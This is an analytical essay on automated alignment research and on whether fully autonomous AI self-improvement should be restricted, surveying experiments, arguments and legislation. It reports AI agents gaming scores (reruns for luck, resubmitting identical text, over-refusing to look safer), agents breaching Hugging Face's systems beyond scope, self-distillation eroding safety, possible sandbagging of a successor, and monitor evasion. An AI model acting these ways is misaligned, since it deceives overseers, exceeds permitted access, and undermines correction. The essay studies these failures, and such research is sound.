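Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for these two failures. The middle-ranked deception method had a Petri rating of 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle-ranked method improved by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. The winners therefore did little or no better in the audits than the middle-ranked methods, as one would expect if much of the difference in their leaderboard scores came from noise or from fitting the benchmarks. The researchers audited only four methods per failure, too few to establish the pattern.

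The methods also did harm that the main score didn't measure. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but with their sample sizes, the check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. If the methods had no effect and the results were independent, all ten would fall about one time in 1,000.

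A check for excessive refusals had a larger effect. In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. Their highest-scoring submission reached 48, but the best one the researchers accepted scored 22. The 48-point submission had become too ready to refuse harmless requests, which is an easy way to look safer. The researchers had anticipated this and added the check before the run, and 69 of the 73 rejections involved it.

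### How the agents compared with human researchers

Anthropic recruited 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who had up to eight hours to devise each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, usually within a working day.

The people wrote proposals but could not see how those proposals performed and revise them. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, so it benefited more from luck than the best of a handful of human ideas did. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

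Anthropic's chart for deception makes the gap look especially large, at 85% for the agents and 20% for people. The human figure averages six researchers' proposals, while the agents' figure averages the best result from each of several runs. Anthropic also says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

In a better-matched experiment, 30 new teams of agents started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. On these well-studied failures, the agents evidently didn't need a person to suggest the method, though people had chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the grounds for rejecting a result.

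### What changed between April and August

The broader score is the best-supported explanation for why the later results carried over. Chen and colleagues gave another team working on prompt injection only one benchmark to improve. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on another, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). They repeated the test with three teams working on disguised harmful requests, giving each team a different benchmark. All three teams improved results on their own benchmarks, but their average effect on the others was close to zero.

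The August agents also submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test examples, which ruled out the label-extraction trick. One AI monitor read each method's code before training, and another searched the records afterwards. The second monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved rerunning the same method to get a luckier score, and one rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the attempts became a reported result. The rate depends on what the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to evade it.

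However, the two studies also used different research problems and different versions of Claude, and no experiment separated all these causes. The August study didn't repeat April's hardest test, which applied a method found on a small model to a production model. Its transfer tests used models of at most about 33 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents used Petri ratings as their target in this experiment, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

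### Choosing what to study

In both studies, people chose the problem. It is much harder to score whether a problem is worth solving than whether a method solves it, and the available tests cover smaller choices than which problem to work on.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic selected 129 moments from its staff's research sessions with Claude where the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed models the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

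The models' 64% win rate came from choices already known to be poor, so they were easy to beat. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At those rates, a model would match the researchers overall only if about 68% of their choices were poor. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judgments compared the known result of the human choice with a guess about the alternative.

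*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models on real outcomes. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but the benchmark supplies the problem and measures only the other two skills. The model under test designs experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent runs them. If a human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach a given score and the model needs 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

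On problems with a clear score, Claude Opus 5.5 used experiments more efficiently than 24 recruited experts. Its multiplier was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the experts' best attempt on each task.

Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the score on four of the tasks and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score visible, and they might also have done worse without it. Both models built their own tests, but Opus 4.5's often predicted the real score poorly.

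Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which makes it easier to mistake luck for progress, especially when there is no reliable final score to check against.

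An AI reviewer found no wholly new idea among 540 of the models' submissions, and the human experts' submissions had none either. Most of the experts' work also combined known techniques.

### Why the runs are hard to inspect

If a score can't settle whether research is good, someone has to read the work. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact describes how hard this was in three projects. In each, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The agents' descriptions became so full of private jargon that the researchers struggled to tell what the agents were doing.

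The researchers' first impressions were also unreliable. One who knew the task well reported that a run had gone smoothly, but missed an agent that had made more than ten near-identical submissions to get a lucky score. Another dismissed a run as worthless, although one agent had spent part of it collecting real data. The team found these episodes by copying an agent's conversation partway through and asking the copy about its goal. The answers were often frank, but the team warns that a model could lie.

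In the worst run, agents had to gather evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. The agents discovered that the same text could score 5.75 or 3.0, and began resubmitting it unchanged. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely improved. The researchers told the agents to try something new, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting. The team acknowledges that the instructions to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged this.

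In the most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it further, they devised harder tests of their own and produced a result that the researchers considered correct and useful. A repeat run went similarly. This suggests that agents can do good research without a score to improve, though the evidence comes from only one of three tasks.

Telling agents about the real goal may not be enough to stop them chasing a score. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reported telling Claude that its true objective was a hidden test set and that the visible score was only a proxy. Claude's last 13 submissions still differed only in their random seeds.

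### A month-long search steered by people

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) reports on a project that kept people involved throughout. The team entered a competition to predict how human cells respond when researchers reduce the activity of particular genes. The competition graded at most two entries a day, so the team's AI agents ran 4,550 experiments against a local proxy for the official score.

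Over 34 days, the official score rose from 0.1041 to 0.2342, at an estimated cost of $7,703. The entry scored 0.2199 on new cell types in the final test, a small drop similar to those of other leading teams, so most of the gain was real.

The first proxy correlated at only 0.24 with the official score. Its test cells were too similar to the training data, and replacing them raised the correlation to 0.79. The agents later found that an entry had gained 0.0115 officially but lost 0.010 on the proxy. They traced the conflict to the proxy's cells, whose more detailed measurements made them less noisy than the competition's. Correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.88.

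The most valuable human contribution was a question about the score. The official grade averaged six measures, one of which was zero for any error above a threshold. Every entry had scored zero on it, so the agents could not tell whether a change had reduced the error. A researcher noticed the zeros and asked for a lower error. The agents began tracking the error directly, and the next record entry gained 0.0448, about a third of the month's improvement.

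The researcher sent 178 steering messages, with a median length of ten words. The agents kept to rules that could be written down and checked, such as never submitting an entry without permission. They were worse at sticking to judgements about where to spend effort. The researcher had to ask them 14 times to use idle processors, and about 13 times to keep exploring after a local success. The project had no matching run without human steering, so how much the messages added overall is unknown.

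### Problems with no agreed score

Wang and colleagues' agents could repair their proxy because they kept receiving official results that contradicted it. Many research questions have no such results. Chen and colleagues point out that some alignment failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with no score to improve. Where people can't agree on what a good answer looks like, they usually have to rely on expert review.

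*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation can make such review less reliable, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Agents that work to satisfy reviewers will remove the mistakes reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones reviewers miss.

Suppose a piece of research contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The first review finds 74 of the 100 errors. If the agents fix those, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, and an equally good second reviewer would find only about 9 of the 26, or 35%. The research now has far fewer errors, but a review that finds few errors is much weaker evidence that few exist.

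Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge work that has no clear score. Researchers would first have to show that the methods work on such judgements. The April study could measure its success only because it already had the correct labels.

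## Does the evidence justify restricting fully autonomous self-improvement?

Goodhart's law supplies one of the main arguments for keeping people involved when AI systems improve themselves. The argument has five steps:

1. A self-improvement loop keeps the changes that score best on a proxy metric.
2. The harder the loop searches, the further the score drifts from the intended objective.
3. Each round builds on the changes that the last one accepted, so errors compound over generations.
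4. People outside the loop can notice what the metric misses.
5. People should therefore stay in the loop.

The third step has the least direct evidence.

### Testing the steps

The first step is nearly true by definition. An automatic loop needs some signal of which version is better, and Chen and colleagues, in their survey of 1,250 papers, describe every such loop as a claim that the signal can substitute for human judgment. They rank signals from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a model's evaluation of its own work, and observe that self-improvement has worked best where the signal is strongest. A proof checker measures whether a proof is valid almost perfectly, but few goals have a comparable measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies an incomplete proxy as the main alignment risk at the stage where a loop selects candidate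 changes.

The second step holds only under some conditions. In many experiments with a gold standard, the true score rose, peaked and then fell. But models trained under a stronger rubric judge kept improving on an outside benchmark, and AIDE²'s research agent kept improving on most of its outside tests. Harder search can widen the gap, and how soon depends on the metric.

The third step combines two claims. One is that errors carry over, which is well supported. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from a model that had already overoptimised, it often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. The other claim is that errors compound, which requires more. Suppose that each round of a loop adds one unit of new error:

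| What happens to the existing error in each round | Total after 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| It shrinks by a fifth, because later changes repair some of it | 5 |
| It stays the same | 20 |
| It grows by a fifth, because a flawed system makes worse choices | 187 |

Only the last row describes compounding, and nobody appears to have measured which row fits a loop that selects its own changes by a score. The theorem about update loops that lose one task per round matches the middle row, but it proves only that such a loop is possible. In AIDE²'s longest run, reward hacking became less common, although the loop did not select for that. The claim that capability gains compound is similarly weak because, as *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out, gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

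The closest direct evidence of compounding comes from Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*. In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The teacher sees a request plus some extra text, and the student learns to respond the same way without the extra text. The updated student becomes the next teacher. The researchers used 20 harmful requests that the starting models refused or answered safely, and added a harmless cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Neither of these cues made the starting models more willing to help with harmful requests.

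After repeated rounds of the feedback "Excellent", Phi-4 complied with 94% of 440 unsafe questions, up from 26%, and Qwen3 complied with 97%, up from 31%. Both models have 14 billion parameters. Their performance on mathematics and instruction-following tasks stayed intact, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have missed the change. Feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals had a smaller effect, raising Qwen3's compliance rate to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters.

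This experiment shows that small and apparently harmless steps can add up to a large loss of safety. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement loops because it did not use a score to select changes. Each round was a single training step on one prompt, a much smaller change than producing a new generation of model. The results also come from the point in training where the models misbehaved most. Training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause the loss of safety, although the researchers could find harmless prompts that did. An ordinary safety benchmark detected the loss.

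Individual cases support the fourth step. A researcher noticed that one of the six measures in the virtual cell competition had been zero for every entry, and Liu and colleagues discovered the invented policies by reading their models' answers. But people can also miss what a metric misses. After Wen's models were trained on approval, evaluators accepted most of their wrong answers in the reading task. In the successful cases, people looked at something the system had not been optimised against or questioned the score itself, so these cases support independent checking more than they support human approval.

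The fifth step depends on the other four, but also on how burdensome human involvement is, how much harm an undetected error could do, and whether a less burdensome check would catch it.

### The case for restriction

The clearest early call for a restriction came from a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI systems should need "explicit human approval and assistance" before they copy or improve themselves, or create new systems of similar or greater ability. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. They were concerned about catastrophic misuse and loss of control in general, not metrics in particular.

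The statement has no legal force, and its wording does not make clear whether a person must approve each change or only the whole run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, researchers started the run and chose its benchmark, but a program decided which agents to keep. The rule would allow most current loops if approving the run is enough, but would forbid many of them if a person has to approve each change. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting, asks developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

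In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that developers should build AI that does research with people at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors. They expect this to be both faster and safer than full autonomy, partly because people and AI currently have different strengths. They also warn that a fully autonomous system may pursue a badly specified goal, for example by treating "solving AI" as a task unrelated to human needs.

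The position paper contains no experiment that compares the two approaches. Its method also relies on proxy metrics, since it proposes training models to score higher on new benchmarks of how well AI collaborates on research. Given the evidence on sycophancy, a model trained this way might learn to be agreeable rather than useful.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could "compound as the models build their successors", becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also considers it possible that models will become aligned and capable enough to solve the problem themselves, or wise enough to stop. Anthropic offers no measurement that would favour either outcome, and adds that people may be unable to build the tools to tell which one is happening. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI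 could soon help build its own successors* that society needs ways to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and said it expected to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September its chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve AI so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). By then, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *How to pace the US frontier*.

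Others, such as Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, call for a full pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. Lifland quotes Amodei's view that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe and what rival countries would do in the meantime, which experiments on metrics can't settle.

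### Objections and replies

Keeping a person involved doesn't remove the proxy, because human researchers chase metrics too. People were responsible for both the private tests on Chatbot Arena and the teaching of test answers in Texarkana.

Part of the difference is scale. If one attempt in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw in the metric, a team that tries ten ideas has a 1% chance of finding it, while an agent that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. People can also decide that a metric is wrong and replace it, though a research team whose funding depends on a leaderboard may be unwilling to.

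Human review can also become a formality. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares human checkers to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to overrule a very capable AI that argues its more capable successor is safe. Speed adds to the problem, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend one day of a five-day week reviewing code would need eight working days a week to review eight times as much at the same speed.

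AI reviewers can take on some of this work. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. One reply to the objection is to have people check less often but more carefully. Conitzer is stricter and considers human judgment essential, because leading models have recently failed in several ways that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. If the process is too fast or complex for people to judge, he sees that as a reason not to start it.

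A third objection is that hidden grading may be enough. AIDE² hid the grade from its research agents and produced a better agent without anyone approving each rewrite. Trends in published research also give this objection some support. Chen and colleagues found that papers in which models correct themselves without outside information have become rare, and that nearly all new systems rely on an external signal, such as running the code. They describe this shift as a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability.

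Hidden grading works well for goals that a program can check, such as faster code or a valid proof. It works less well for honesty or good judgment, because someone first has to turn these into a test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that any approximation of safety will almost certainly be open to reward hacking, especially under automated oversight, and asks how developers can stop replacing one flawed proxy with another. Hidden tests also become less reliable if a loop can read its past grades, as AIDE²'s outer loop could, so someone has to keep supplying new tests that the loop has not influenced.

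### Would false progress stop a loop by itself?

If a self-improvement loop accepts changes that only look like improvements, the resulting system should be no better at making the next change. Goodhart's law would then slow self-improvement and make runaway growth less likely.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it turns into noise. He also doubts that "self" is the right word, since recent gains depend on training with answers that a program can verify, and each automatic signal replaces human judgment only for a particular task. In an experiment he describes, AI agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major AI conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents could build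 the experimental set-up, but they did not switch approaches when one was obviously failing.

This is a good reason to doubt that a loop with a poor metric would produce explosive growth. However, tests measure coding ability fairly well but barely measure restraint, so a loop that selects for coding could make real progress while its models became less safe. Abdel Sadek's models suggest this is possible, since they became far more willing to help with harmful requests while their mathematical performance held up. A loop can also do harm without explosive growth, because a company can deploy an unsafe model after a few rounds of modest improvement.

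Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives a different reason to expect less runaway growth. People fear a more capable AI because it might not share their goals, and an AI would have the same reason to fear building a more capable successor. Salib argues that the outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved version. He thinks AI will probably recognise the danger before it can solve alignment, and so will prefer to wait. He therefore predicts a temporary plateau at roughly human level, at least if AI systems get their way.

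Today's loops don't give AI systems that choice. Developers start the loop, and a program prompts the system for one change after another. AIDE²'s outer loop proposed 99 rewrites, and the researchers reported no reluctance on its part. The prediction could come true for more independent systems, but oversight would still be necessary. An AI that wanted to avoid being replaced might quietly do poor work on its successor, and people would need a way to detect that. Salib himself says his argument does not count against careful regulation, because AI could cause catastrophes without improving itself.

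### Better metrics as an alternative

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) accepts much of the evidence about metrics but rejects the fear of runaway AI. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if developers train and monitor them better. In his view, companies are producing "distorted intelligence" by repeatedly adjusting one general model to score well on imperfect metrics, such as user approval or completed tasks. He cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' reasoning included a note that this was out of scope, followed by the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

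Acemoglu proposes models for clearly defined areas, such as legal work, with simpler metrics that are harder to game. The training experiments partly support this, since rewarding models for cheating on code made them misbehave elsewhere. Keeping tasks in separate models could therefore limit the damage. Acemoglu acknowledges that nobody can be sure whether this kind of overfitting explains the recent failures.

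Simpler metrics are a more doubtful remedy. When Anthropic's agents optimized for a single benchmark, their gains barely carried over to others. When they optimized for a score that combined several benchmarks, they produced methods that carried over better. A metric that is hard to game may therefore need to be fairly complicated, and legal work has many qualities that no simple score would capture. The proposal also doesn't settle how much autonomy a self-improvement loop should have, since a narrow model could also improve itself without supervision.

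### Who gains if only some developers stop

A restriction that binds only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead. Conitzer models this as a game in which two developers each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A developer that starts gains a benefit of 1 and causes an expected harm of r to each of the two developers.

If the harms add together, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. Both therefore start if r is below 1, and each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is above 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: each developer gains by starting, but both would be better off with a binding agreement not to. If r is above 1, even a developer that cares only about itself does better by not starting.

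A second self-improvement loop may add no risk, because self-improvement may be either disastrous whoever starts it or safe for everyone. If so, and if r is 1.5, a developer that holds back loses 1.5 if the other starts and nothing otherwise, while a developer that starts loses 0.5 either way. Each developer therefore does best by making the same choice as the other, and should hold back if it puts the chance of the other starting below one third. Under these assumptions, inspections could make a restriction stable just by giving each developer enough confidence that the other is holding back.

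The model leaves out the extra loss of being the only one without the technology, which is probably what governments fear most. Inspections would also be hard to arrange. Anthropic notes that developers can hide a training run much more easily than a country can hide a missile silo. It also notes that if one company paused alone, that would mainly change who leads. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls the company's proposal "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

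Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that limits in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain. The objection also applies much more to a pause than to a requirement for better tests. A developer that checks its self-improvement loop against fresh tests loses some speed but avoids building on false gains.

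### What each restriction would catch

Proposals to keep people involved range from approving every change to limiting the speed of progress. Three failures from the experiments give a rough way to compare them: the agent that removed the markers its detector relied on, a research agent whose changes fit the public data too closely, and a model that became less safe while its mathematics scores stayed the same.

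| Restriction | Removed markers | Fit to public data | Hidden loss of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each change | Probably, if they read the code | Probably not, since the code can look sensible | Probably not, since nobody can read a change in the model's parameters |
| People control only the evaluator | Not necessarily | Only if they notice and change the test | Only if they include a safety test |
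| Outsiders run held-out tests | Probably | Yes, with enough data | Yes, if the tests cover safety |
| A limit on the pace of progress | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |
| A company threshold for automated research | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly |

Controlling the evaluator offers limited protection against problems like the removed markers, because the agent's own code produced the log that the evaluator read. People would have to control everything that feeds into the score.

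Outside tests catch the most failures in this comparison, but the three cases are skewed in their favour because researchers discovered two of the failures by running such tests. Outside tests would miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, and a model might behave differently when it recognises a test. A person who reads the changes has some chance of catching both problems. Limiting the pace of self-improvement does not itself catch errors, but it gives people more time to run tests and read results.

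The evidence therefore justifies requiring that someone independent of a loop regularly check its metric against fresh tests. This rule would prohibit fully autonomous self-improvement in the strict sense, but it would add little work today, since people already audit the outcomes in nearly all the loops that Chen and colleagues surveyed. The case for having a person approve every change is weaker, because reviewers miss subtle faults and soon fall behind. Justifying a general pause requires a further premise, either that errors compound or that the possible harm is too great to wait for proof. The second premise is somewhat persuasive, since researchers may be able to measure compounding in powerful systems only by running the loops that worry them.

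### The current status of restrictions

No federal law on AI self-improvement is in force, but three proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act addresses self-improvement most directly. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December.

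*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft does not itself impose such a ban, and much would depend on what oversight CAISI accepted as meaningful.

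Under one proposal, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. Testing at that stage matters because a self-improvement loop can run for many rounds before a company releases anything. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws.

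Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the government could order a company to halt almost immediately in an emergency. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over those 18 months. Outside checks may come sooner. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

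California may move faster than Congress. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) says SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, was introduced on 7 December. He supports it, although he says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year ago. SB 11, introduced at the same time, would impose an outright moratorium.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) explains the bill's two main limits, which would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research. The second would bar a model's developer from using it to automate that research until a waiting period has passed since the model's parameters last changed. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

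A waiting period would slow compounding by reducing the number of generations in a year. If each generation takes a month to build, adding a three-month wait cuts the number from twelve a year to three. An error that grew by a fifth per generation would then multiply by 1.7 in a year instead of 8.9. But the waiting period restarts only when the parameters change, so a loop that rewrites only its harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, could apparently continue during the wait.

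The bill also shows how Goodhart's law can affect a restriction. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, point out that the bill lets developers choose how to measure their computing power. A company could pick the method that gives the lowest share of computing power used for research. It could also use smaller models, which the limits don't cover. Independent checks of the reported figures would begin only 18 months after the cap.

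Companies have also set limits for themselves. Anthropic has a threshold for dramatically accelerated AI research, but benchmark data can't show whether it has been crossed, and such a threshold restricts development only once the company acts on it.

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists five principles, including outside audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training. A company can take voluntary steps at once, but it can also reverse them. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*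 argues that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development.
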